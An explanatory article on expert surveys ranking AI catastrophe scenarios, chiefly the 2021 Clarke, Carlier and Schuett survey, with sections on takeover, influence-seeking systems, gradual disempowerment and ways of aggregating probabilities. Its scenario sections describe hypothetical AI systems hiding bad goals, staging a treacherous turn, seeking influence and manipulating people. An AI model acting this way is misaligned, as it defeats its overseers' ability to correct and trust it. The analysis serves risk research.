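# Expert surveys on which AI catastrophe scenarios are most likely

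## What the surveys ask, and the scenarios they ask about

Expert surveys on AI catastrophe scenarios are questionnaires and forecasting exercises in which people who study artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the probabilities of different ways it might bring disaster on humanity as a whole. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that they would eventually "take control". Surveys on the subject are much more recent. Most ask how likely a catastrophe is, but a few ask what it would look like. The best known of these few is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in June 2021.

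### Two questions

People in the field often call a person's overall estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine learning researchers, reports that the median respondent in one large survey appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%.

One type of question asks respondents to assume that a catastrophe has happened and divide 100% among its possible causes. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguished the 2021 survey from earlier ones, which had asked how likely a catastrophe was.

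The answer to this question is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Multiplying it by the overall risk gives the probability of the particular disaster. If a researcher puts the overall risk at 10% and gives deliberate misuse of AI a 30% share of it, her probability of a catastrophe through misuse is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%. A colleague who also puts the overall risk at 10% but gives misuse only a 5% share arrives at 0.5%, so the two disagree only about the likely causes. Someone else might put the overall risk at 50% and still give misuse a 30% share, which makes 15%. His conditional answer is the same as the first researcher's, although he thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely. A survey that collects only conditional shares therefore doesn't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

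The "catastrophe" in these questions is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The second part of that definition matters because several of the scenarios below leave people alive. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humans could stay numerous and prosperous and still lose any meaningful say in where civilisation goes. This counts as permanent disempowerment only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Which kinds of influence matter, and whose, is partly a value judgment, so respondents may draw the line in different places.

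A survey also has to combine many answers into one figure, such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people give a scenario probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 20%. A single extreme answer can change the mean a lot without changing the median.

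### The five scenarios of the 2021 survey

A risk scenario (or threat model) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave their respondents five, each with a short description and a reference to its source, plus an "other scenarios" option. Three of the five depend on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and the other two involve humans causing harm on purpose.

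The oldest scenario is takeover by a single system. Respondents read about one AI with goals "hostile to humanity" that "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination" and leaves a future with "very little of what we value". The idea comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The researchers who ran the survey named the scenario after the book but came to think this was probably a mistake, since Bostrom describes many scenarios and this is just the one most people remember. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) finds that the book's argument assumes discontinuity, meaning that superintelligent AI arrives through a sudden jump in one system's abilities rather than through gradual progress. Without the jump, it is hard to see how one system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough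 to overpower everyone else. With gradual progress, developers could also learn by trial and error, because weaker systems with bad goals would try to hide them and get caught. A "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and rebels once it is strong, would then be much less of a surprise.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a malicious system would catch its makers off guard. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) calls this idea a stereotype and describes a two-part alternative. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett based a scenario on each part.

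Part 2 became the scenario of influence-seeking systems. The survey describes "multiple AIs accidentally being trained to seek influence" that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, leaving humans extinct or permanently without influence over the future. In Christiano's account, training is in effect a search through a huge number of possible behaviours that keeps whatever scores well. A system that pursues influence for its own sake will score well too, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way of getting influence. Screening for good behaviour doesn't solve this, since it also selects for systems that merely look well behaved. Such systems are useful for years, and society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. In what Christiano called "going out with a bang", some shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack,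 then sets off a cascade of failures.

Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. One reason for hope is that training changes successful systems in small steps, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to pretend to behave well for its own ends.

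The catastrophe in Part 1 is gradual, and Christiano calls it "going out with a whimper". In the survey's wording, AIs pursue "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", and people permanently lose "some" influence over the future (the influence-seeking scenario has "all"). Christiano points out that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and machine learning makes the imbalance worse because it can try enormous numbers of strategies against any measurable target. For a while people notice the damage and correct the targets, but eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and people leave them to the same trial-and-error methods. Police forces end up producing a false sense of security, and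 advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money had an effect. People do get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The survey's wording did not specify how much influence people must lose for the outcome to count as an existential catastrophe, so respondents had to decide for themselves.

The war scenario in the survey is a war between humans, "exacerbated by developments in AI", and it does not require misaligned AI. The immediate cause is what humans deliberately do with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons. The scenario comes from Dafoe (2018), *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which lists great-power war among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *AI Governance* describes two ways AI could lead to such a war. AI might give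 one side a large first-strike advantage, shift the balance of power or create new means of destruction, and any of these could tempt a great power into a preventive war. AI could also make a crisis harder to interpret and speed up escalation beyond what humans can manage, leading to a war nobody wanted.

The remaining scenario on the list is misuse, defined as "intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors" that ends in existential catastrophe, excluding misuse within a war that AI brought about. The survey takes this scenario from Karnofsky (2016), *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post explaining why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky argues that AI could speed up the invention of other, enormously powerful technologies, which authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power could then obtain. He distinguishes misuse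 from "accident risks", in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal or fails to cope with a change in its surroundings.

War and misuse are debatable entries on a list of existential risks. Adamczewski thought these dangers were rarely existential in scale, although he noted as an advantage that they don't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. One reader of his post was unsure what made them specific to AI, since any important technology can lead to wars and arm criminals. The survey's wording partly addresses this for war by requiring that AI be a large enough factor that the catastrophe would not have happened without it.

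### Gradual disempowerment

Another scenario has become prominent since the survey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a takeover, a sudden jump in capabilities or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems.

They argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these institutions can't run without people. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of it, so businesses need humans both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI does all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people, and people will lose much of their leverage. Firms and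 states that insist on keeping humans in charge will lose out to those that don't.

One system can't easily make up for people's loss of influence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue, which weakens their political position. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but have little say over anything. In the harsher one, they can't compete with AI systems for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder loss as existential if it is permanent.

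This scenario resembles Christiano's Part 1, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as related work. Both scenarios unfold slowly and can look like prosperity from the inside, and in both, reform fails because the forces at work are stronger than the reformers. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, the drift can continue even when every AI system follows its specification, because institutions have stopped needing humans. Better technical alignment would do much to solve Christiano's problem, but by their account it would not be enough to solve this one.

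A critic, writing in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether the difference holds up. The critic describes the most distinctive version as similar to Christiano's whimper with "somewhat better alignment", and thinks the other convincing versions end with power in the hands of a few people. The critic doubts that the few politicians and company heads in control would let themselves be pushed aside if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. Disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is, the critic guesses, about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. A slow process also gives people time to notice what is happening and respond, which was one of Karnofsky's reasons in 2016 for paying less attention to the effects of widespread AI use. Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not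 help, since whoever acts on it alone falls behind.

The idea of slow scenarios is older than the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom, who in 2002 described human potential or core values wearing away over a long period. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished abrupt, "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact until they cross a critical threshold. But slow scenarios have only recently been recognised as a family. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual accounts, still treats them as a new class of scenario.

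### Why anyone surveyed scenarios

In the summer of 2020, only one of the field's scenarios had a book arguing for it, and that argument was being questioned. A month before the survey went out, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long interview with a researcher who had been re-examining the case made by Bostrom and others. Much of the doubt concerned the jump in capabilities. If progress is gradual, the objection runs, people will encounter misaligned systems while these are still weak, and can correct them. A commenter on Adamczewski's post countered that an early system might be visibly misaligned and hard to fix, yet useful enough that people keep using it.

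The newer scenarios avoided the contested assumption, but nobody had worked them out in comparable detail. Christiano set out his two parts in a blog post. The misuse scenario came from a paragraph in a funder's announcement, and the war scenario from a document written to pose research questions. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett complained that most of this writing lacked the detail of a book and the rigour of peer review, and that it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found plausible.

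Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave two reasons for their survey. Analysing a scenario properly takes a lot of time, so it helps to know which ones leading researchers take seriously before choosing where to start. Those researchers' views also shape what the wider community believes, so the full range of them ought to be public. Adamczewski had made a related point the year before, that people who agreed AI risk was important often didn't make clear which argument had persuaded them, although the choice of strategy depends on it. For example, a method for giving an AI system the right goals does little to stop two nuclear powers from misjudging each other in a crisis. The survey listed the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions.

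## The 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers to fill in an online questionnaire, and 75 (56%) did. They wanted people who already worked on AI safety, the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended, or on AI governance, the study of how states, companies and other institutions should handle AI. These researchers were likely to know the scenarios already. Three of the five scenarios came from people at organisations that received the questionnaire. Bostrom and Dafoe were at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy.

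### Who received the questionnaire

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* names twelve organisations and mentions some independent researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, do mostly technical work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Partnership on AI work on policy and industry practice. Five more study or campaign on large-scale risks in general: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The other two are AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy.

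No AI company appears on the list, but the list is partial and company staff may have been invited. Rob Bensinger's survey on the size of the overall risk, which came out at about the same time, did go to researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a catalogue of such studies, gives the response rate for Bensinger's survey as 38% (44 of roughly 117), well below the 56% for the survey discussed here.

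Of the 135 researchers invited, 75 responded, so the views of the other 60 are unknown. Astral Codex Ten points out that in older surveys of AI experts, the least speculative people may have ignored the questionnaire because they thought the whole issue was stupid. That is less of a concern here because the invitees worked on the issue professionally, but some may have declined because they thought the five scenarios were a poor way to divide up the problem. With 75 respondents, each person accounts for about 1.3 percentage points in any result that covers the whole sample.

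### What respondents had to do

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, meaning any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Respondents then gave a probability to each of the five scenarios (takeover by a single system, influence-seeking systems, systems that pursue easy-to-measure goals, war, and misuse) and to "other scenarios". Two of the descriptions contained exclusions so that the same catastrophe would not count twice. For example, if a pathogen designed with AI's help ends civilisation, the catastrophe counts as misuse if terrorists designed and used it, but as war if a state released it in a war that would not have happened without AI.

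In the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke said the instructions told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out some guesses from people new to an idea, though an hour is still not much time. It also means that each average may come from a slightly different group. For example, a policy researcher who had never looked closely at Christiano's post might have answered for war and misuse but left both of his scenarios blank. The published results don't show how many people skipped each scenario.

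Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 ("completely certain, like probability estimates for a fair dice"). This rating indicates how sure respondents were of the probabilities they gave. Someone who gives a 17% chance of rolling a six is sure of that number and wouldn't change it after further reading, but a researcher who gives war a 17% chance might be ready to say 5% after an afternoon's conversation with a colleague.

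Respondents could use the comments to describe the "other" scenarios they had in mind. They also reported whether their estimate of the likelihood of takeover by a single system had fallen since their first year in the field.

### The answers

The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other". No named scenario had a much higher median or mean than the others. The means are higher than the medians because some respondents put most of their probability on one scenario.

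The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the scenarios and "other" were meant to cover every possibility. Medians need not add up to 100%, even when each respondent's answers do, because each median is calculated separately and the middle respondent for war may not be the middle respondent for misuse. The six medians together may therefore not match any one respondent's views.

The survey's means add up to slightly more than 100%. A preprint of the full paper gives means of 16% for takeover by a single system, 16% for influence-seeking systems and 18% for easy-to-measure goals. Adding at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for "other", brings the total to about 105% or more. This is probably because respondents could skip options. If someone leaves misuse blank and divides the full 100% among the remaining options, the means for those options rise, but the mean for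 misuse doesn't fall because it covers only the people who answered. The preprint's combined figure of 26% for war and misuse fits this explanation, since it is lower than the 30% that two separate means of 15% would suggest.

"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, but it covers everything outside the five listed scenarios, so the figure doesn't show that experts found any single unlisted scenario more likely than those five. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett read the comments in which respondents described these other scenarios. Most had no public write-up, and people had explored the rest in less detail than the five on the list. At least a few were variations on takeover by a single system or on one of Christiano's two stories. The published summary doesn't describe any of them, so outsiders can't tell from it which unlisted dangers these leading researchers took seriously.

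The median confidence rating was 2, one step below the middle of the scale. The respondents were specialists who had been told to leave out anything they had barely considered, yet at least half of them rated their estimates closer to random than to certain. With confidence this low, the difference between a median of 10% for one scenario and 12.5% for another is not meaningful.

### How much of the risk comes from misaligned AI

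Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns the three misalignment scenarios on the list, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that concern about such scenarios was still common but "far from the only kind" researchers had.

The 50% is the median of the respondents' totals, each found by adding one person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios. It is well above the sum of the three separate medians, which is between 30% and 37.5%. Suppose three researchers each give 40% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the other two. Each researcher's total is 50%, so the median total is also 50%, but the median for each scenario is 5%, and those three medians add up to only 15%. So people can agree on how much of the danger comes from misaligned AI while disagreeing about how the takeover would happen.

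Respondents probably gave misaligned AI somewhat more than half, since some of the "other" answers were variations on these scenarios. Even if all of the "other" answers were, the average share could not have been more than about three quarters, because respondents gave the remaining quarter to war and misuse.

Most respondents (69%) also said that they had lowered their estimate for takeover by a single system since their first year in AI safety or governance. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that respondents may have done so because they came to expect something else to happen first, and not because they doubted Bostrom's argument, in particular the sudden jump in capabilities that critics had been attacking. For example, a war that ruined civilisation in 2040 would prevent an AI takeover in 2060, even if the argument for a takeover were sound.

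Another reason for caution applies if respondents were thinking of takeover's share of the total risk, as they had been for the main question. Shares must add up to 100%, so a new scenario can gain only at the expense of the old ones, and almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey came out. Someone who joined the field in 2014 might have given takeover by a single system an 80% share for lack of other candidates. If she put the overall risk at 5% then, her probability of that takeover was 4%. If she now puts the overall risk at 20% and gives the scenario a 20% share, her probability is still 4%, even though the share has fallen by three quarters. The 69% also depends on memory, as respondents had to recall opinions that in some cases were many years old.

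### What the researchers recommended

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that takeover by a single system had received far more scrutiny than any of the alternatives, yet respondents found it no more likely than the rest. They recommended working out the neglected scenarios in more detail and looking for new ones, since respondents had given so much probability to "other". They saw signs of demand for such work. Christiano and the researcher Andrew Critch had recently published "failure stories" that readers seemed to appreciate, and AI Impacts had collected stories about possible futures with AI.

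They also raised an objection to their own advice. These questions may be too hard for more analysis to help, since considerable disagreement remained after researchers had made some attempts to clarify them. They answered that there had been few attempts and that plenty of easy progress was still available. The survey can't settle which view is right, because it recorded opinions at one moment and didn't test what would change them. The 69% weakly supports the hopeful view, since it suggests that most people in the field had changed their minds about at least one scenario during years when others criticised it and proposed rivals. It is unknown whether the arguments persuaded them or they were only responding to a change in what colleagues were talking about.

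The survey team wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They described the design's limitations in a separate document and asked readers to treat the findings cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many.

### How the first readers took it

The survey came out on 8 June 2021. Eight days later, Rohin Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of his newsletter on AI alignment research, summarized the headline result as all scenarios being "roughly equally likely". He added that the individual researchers were opinionated and had not just spread their probability evenly. Someone who saw only the averages might think the respondents had no views, because an even split over six options gives each about 17%, close to the means for the five named scenarios.

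The same issue covered a separate survey by Bensinger, in which the median estimates of the risk were 20% from too little technical safety research and 30% from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Shah called those numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and told readers not to quote them as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. He saw the disagreement about scenarios in the survey of safety and governance researchers as one more reason not to take Bensinger's numbers too seriously.

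That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People can be justified in expecting a bad outcome without knowing how it will happen, as when a doctor expects a frail patient to die within the year but can't say from which illness. But the doctor has records of many similar patients, while estimates of AI risk have to rest on arguments about particular routes to disaster. If one researcher bases a 30% estimate on takeover by a single system and another bases the same estimate on war, and each finds the other's route implausible, their matching totals are not two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion.

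Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten discussed the survey later that summer, with information from the full paper that the public summary lacks. He reported that respondents had also estimated the overall risk, with a median of about 10%, about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. As AI Impacts notes, the survey aimed to compare scenarios rather than estimate the probability of the risks, so these figures were a by-product.

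Calculating the median probability of a particular catastrophe requires each respondent's own pair of answers, one for the overall risk and one for that scenario's share of it, which only the full data contain. Multiplying the median overall risk of 10% by the median share of 10% to 12.5% for any one scenario gives about 1%, but the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products.

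Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank above the other scenarios. He reasoned that even if the speculation about superintelligent systems is entirely correct, people could use AI to destroy themselves before such systems exist. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett raised the same point about timing when discussing the 69%. Part of the reason for the result may be that respondents were dividing probability among existential catastrophes only. A researcher who thinks a terrible AI-enabled war is much more likely than a takeover may still give war a small share if she expects humanity to recover from nearly all such wars.

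He also reported that people in government and policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried slightly more about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. He estimated from the graphs that the difference was something like 10% versus 15%.

Alexander concluded that concerns had diversified over the past few years and that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong. The published figures support both conclusions. He also concluded that even people who work on alignment mostly assign a "low" probability, around 10%, to unaligned AI causing human extinction. But the respondents' 10% covered every existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars, misuse and outcomes that people survive, so the figure for extinction through misaligned AI alone would have to be lower.

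### The unpublished paper

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives an abbreviated version of the results. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in June 2021 that they had a full version and might publish it later, and they offered to share it with anyone who explained why they wanted it. No full version seems to have appeared since, and in June 2026 the LessWrong profile of one of the three still listed only that post. The post links to the questionnaire and the list of limitations.

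People have used the short version anyway. Michael Aird added the six medians to the conditional estimates section of his database of published existential risk estimates the day after the post went up, and other forum posts were still citing the survey in May 2024. When a social scientist asked in 2022 whether anyone had done something similar with AI researchers in general, Clarke pointed to the large surveys of machine learning researchers but noted that they cover the overall probability of very bad outcomes, not scenarios in any detail.

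## How far apart the answers were

The six medians in the 2021 survey were within ten percentage points of each other, but individual researchers gave very different answers. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes this spread by reporting how many people rated scenarios as unlikely, the highest answers, the interquartile range and the mean absolute deviation.

### Measures of spread

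Nearly all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. For a probability of 5% or less, the shares were 77% for at least one scenario and 51% for at least two. Someone who gives three options at most 10% each has at least 70% left for the other three, so most respondents considered some options much more likely than others.

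These counts show that people had opinions, but not that their opinions differed. If all 75 respondents had given the same answer, with 10% for each of the five named scenarios and 50% for "other", every one of them would still have given at most 10% to at least three scenarios.

The highest answers are better evidence of disagreement. For each of the five scenarios, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Each person's answers had to total 100%, so nobody could give 70% to two scenarios, and at least five people must have given that much to different ones. Five people are only 7% of the sample, though, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett didn't publish how many respondents gave answers that high.

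The interquartile range is the difference between the value that a quarter of the answers fall below and the value that a quarter exceed, so it leaves out the extremes. For takeover by a single system, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more, a range of 15 percentage points.

That was the smallest range in the survey, and the largest was 31 points. Since no answer can be below 0%, the top of the 31-point range must have been at least 31%. So about a quarter of respondents thought the option with that range made up nearly a third of the risk or more, although no option had a median above 20%.

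The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the answers from their mean. If three people answer 5%, 10% and 30%, the mean is 15%, the distances are 10, 5 and 15 points, and the mean absolute deviation is 10 points. For takeover by a single system, the mean answer was about 16% and the mean absolute deviation was 13 points. Across the six options, the deviation ranged from 9 to 18 points.

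### Six opposed camps

To help readers judge whether 13 points is a lot, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett compared it with an extreme case. Suppose the respondents split into six equal camps, and each camp gives 100% to its own option and 0% to the other five. For any one option, a sixth of the answers are 100% and five sixths are 0%, so the mean is 1/6, or 16.7%. The answers of 100% are 5/6 away from this mean, and the answers of 0% are 1/6 away. The average distance is

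(1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × (1/6) × (5/6) = 10/36,

or about 28 points. Complete agreement would give 0. The survey's values of 9 to 18 points are therefore between a third and two thirds of the way to total polarisation, and the 13 points for takeover by a single system are a little under halfway.

The comparison works best for the five named scenarios, because their means of 15% to 18% are close to a sixth. The "other" option had a mean of 25%, for which the most extreme possible split would give 37.5 points.

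If six equal camps of respondents each give a share *x* to their favourite option and divide the rest evenly among the other five, the mean absolute deviation is (*x* − 1/6)/3. A deviation of 13 points then means that each camp gives its favourite about 56% and every other option about 9%. Across the survey's full range of 9 to 18 points, the favourite's share runs from 44% to 71%.

The real respondents probably did not form camps like these, judging by the interquartile ranges. If six equal camps were each certain of a different option, five sixths of the answers for any option would be 0%. Both quartiles would then be 0%, making the interquartile range zero despite the complete disagreement between camps. In the survey, every interquartile range was at least 15 points. The middle half of the answers therefore varied too, so a few answers of 70% can't account for the whole spread.

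### Equal medians from opposed views

Scenarios can have similar medians even when individual experts don't find them about equally likely. In the table, for example, five imaginary respondents each give 60% to a different scenario.

| Respondent | Single system | Influence-seeking | Easy-to-measure goals | War | Misuse | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
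| B | 5% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 10% |

Every median is 10%, and each of the five named scenarios has a mean of 18%. Yet each respondent thinks one scenario is at least six times as likely as any other. If all five respondents had instead given 18% to each named scenario and 10% to "other", the means would be the same, but there would be no disagreement.

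As in the survey, the medians for the three misalignment scenarios (the first three columns) sum to much less than the median of the respondents' totals. The medians sum to 30%, while the totals are 80%, 75%, 70%, 20% and 25%, with a median of 70%. To measure how likely experts think a group of scenarios is, one has to add up each person's answers before taking the median.

If everyone answers every item, the item means sum to the mean of everyone's totals. In the table, the three misalignment means sum to 54%, which is also the mean of the five totals. The preprint's means for the same scenarios sum to 50%, which is also the survey's median total.

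The table can also show how much a skipped item changes the means. Suppose A leaves misuse blank because she has never looked into it, and gives 65% instead of 60% to takeover by a single system. The mean for takeover by a single system rises from 18% to 19%. The mean for misuse rises from 18% to about 21%, because it no longer includes her low answer and covers only the other four people. The six means then sum to about 104%, so one blank among thirty answers is enough to produce roughly the excess seen in the survey.

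### Whether the field splits into schools

On the day the survey came out, Bensinger asked in the discussion below it whether there were strong correlations between the scenarios that respondents considered more likely. Such correlations would suggest that the disagreement followed a few schools of thought rather than being scattered. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who give one scenario a high probability tend to give the other a high one too, and negative if they tend to give the other a low one. Three days later, Clarke posted the coefficients for the pairs of scenarios and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios".

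The probabilities people gave to war and to misuse were not strongly correlated, which counts against a division of the field into one group worried about misaligned AI and another worried about what people do with AI. If the field were divided that way, people who gave a high probability to war would usually give a high one to misuse too. The result also fits the small gap between policy and technical researchers that Astral Codex Ten estimated from the full paper's graphs.

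Correlations between answers can be weak even when experts disagree strongly. When answers must sum to 100%, a higher answer for one option forces lower answers elsewhere. With six options that all vary equally, the average correlation between pairs has to be −0.2. Even total polarisation, with six equal-sized camps each certain of a different option, would produce a correlation of exactly −0.2 for every pair.

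Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had answered for every scenario, including those they had thought about for less than an hour. Each correlation includes only people who answered both items in a pair, so each may describe a slightly different group.

Some of the spread may also come from respondents classifying the same events under different scenarios. For example, if military AI systems pursued influence of their own and kept a war going, one researcher might count this as war and another as influence-seeking systems, although both expected the same outcome. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the survey team acknowledged limits to how mutually exclusive the scenarios were and advised readers to treat the results only as "signposts".

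### Disagreement and uncertainty

The interquartile range and the mean absolute deviation measure only how far apart the answers were. They don't measure how sure respondents were, and people can disagree even when each is sure of their answer. If all 75 respondents had given every option 17% because they didn't know what to think, both measures would be zero.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* says that answers should reflect each expert's own uncertainty, and that experts often have to give both a best estimate and a separate assessment of how uncertain it is. It also warns that experts who are asked how well they know an average often report how much outcomes vary instead, for example from patient to patient.

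The survey's median confidence rating of 2 out of 6 shows that people were unsure, but it can't be converted into a range of probabilities. Suppose one researcher gives war 10% but would accept anything from 2% to 30%, and another gives it 20%. They barely disagree, because 20% is well within the first researcher's range. If the first researcher would accept only 8% to 12%, they disagree a great deal. Their answers are 10 percentage points apart in both cases. Similarly, the interquartile range of 5% to 20% for takeover by a single system shows how answers varied across the group, but not what range any one person had in mind.

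Low confidence also makes the spread harder to interpret. Someone with only a vague sense of a probability may write 5% one day and 15% the next, which widens the spread between people even if their underlying views are the same. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would have shown how large these swings were, but the survey had only one round. It would also help to know whether the people who gave 70% or more to one scenario were more confident than the rest. If they were, the field has some specialists who firmly disagree, and if they weren't, some of the most extreme answers may be little more than guesses.

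### Ways of combining the answers

The median and the mean are the usual ways to combine many answers into one, but some forecasters prefer to pool odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% becomes 1.5, 10% becomes 1/9 and 5% becomes 1/19. Pooling five people's answers means multiplying their odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability. Each named scenario in the table above has one answer of 60%, two of 10% and two of 5%, so its pooled odds are about 0.139, or a probability of 12.2%.

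When several options are mutually exclusive, pooling odds gives probabilities that don't sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that defends the mean, gives an example with three experts and three options, exactly one of which must be true. Each expert gives 50% to a different option and 25% to each of the others. Pooling their odds gives each option 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

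A related method corrects the total. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, take the geometric mean of two people's probabilities for each option (the square root of their product) and then divide by the sum over all options. With five people the square root becomes a fifth root. For the imaginary respondents the four methods give these results:

| Method | Each named scenario | Other | Total of all six |
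|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Mean | 18% | 10% | 100% |
| Pooled odds | 12.2% | 10% | 71% |
| Geometric pooling | 16.9% | 15.6% | 100% |

All five respondents gave "other" exactly 10%, but geometric pooling raises it to 15.6%. Disagreement lowers the geometric means of the named scenarios, and rescaling the means to total 100% then increases the share of "other", on which everyone agreed. The method also fails if every option gets 0% from someone, as happens with six camps that are each certain of a different option. Every geometric mean is then zero, so rescaling would require dividing by zero.

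The methods also react differently to very small answers. Suppose one respondent lowers an answer for war from 5% to 0.1%. The median stays at 10% and the mean falls from 18% to 17%, but the pooled odds fall by about half, from 12.2% to 5.9%. This is useful if the person has strong evidence against the scenario, but in a survey where the typical respondent rated the estimates as closer to random than certain, the difference between 5% and 0.1% may mean very little. The mean is more sensitive to large answers. In the table, 12 of the 18 points for each scenario come from the one person who favours it. A commenter on the forum post gave an extreme example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at about 1 in 10. The mean is then about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

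The right method depends on how the experts arrived at their answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the mean is correct if one expert has the right answer, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is right. If the experts hold separate pieces of evidence, the four methods can all be wrong. Suppose two people both start at 50%, each finds independent evidence against a claim, and each moves to 25%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should go down to 10%, but all four methods give 25%.

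Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in which geometric pooling does better than the mean. Two people start with the same open mind about whether a coin is biased, and each tosses it 100 times without seeing the other's tosses. One gets 70 heads and the other gets 30. The 200 tosses together suggest a fair coin, but averaging the two people's probabilities leaves two peaks, one near each person's result. Geometric pooling correctly gives a single peak at 50%, but it uses only half of the evidence, because the result is the same as if someone had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses.

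Unlike the two people with the coin, AI researchers have mostly read the same arguments and differ in how convincing they find them. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that when people start from different assumptions, geometric pooling blends those assumptions as well as their evidence, which is a drawback for anyone who wanted only the other person's evidence.

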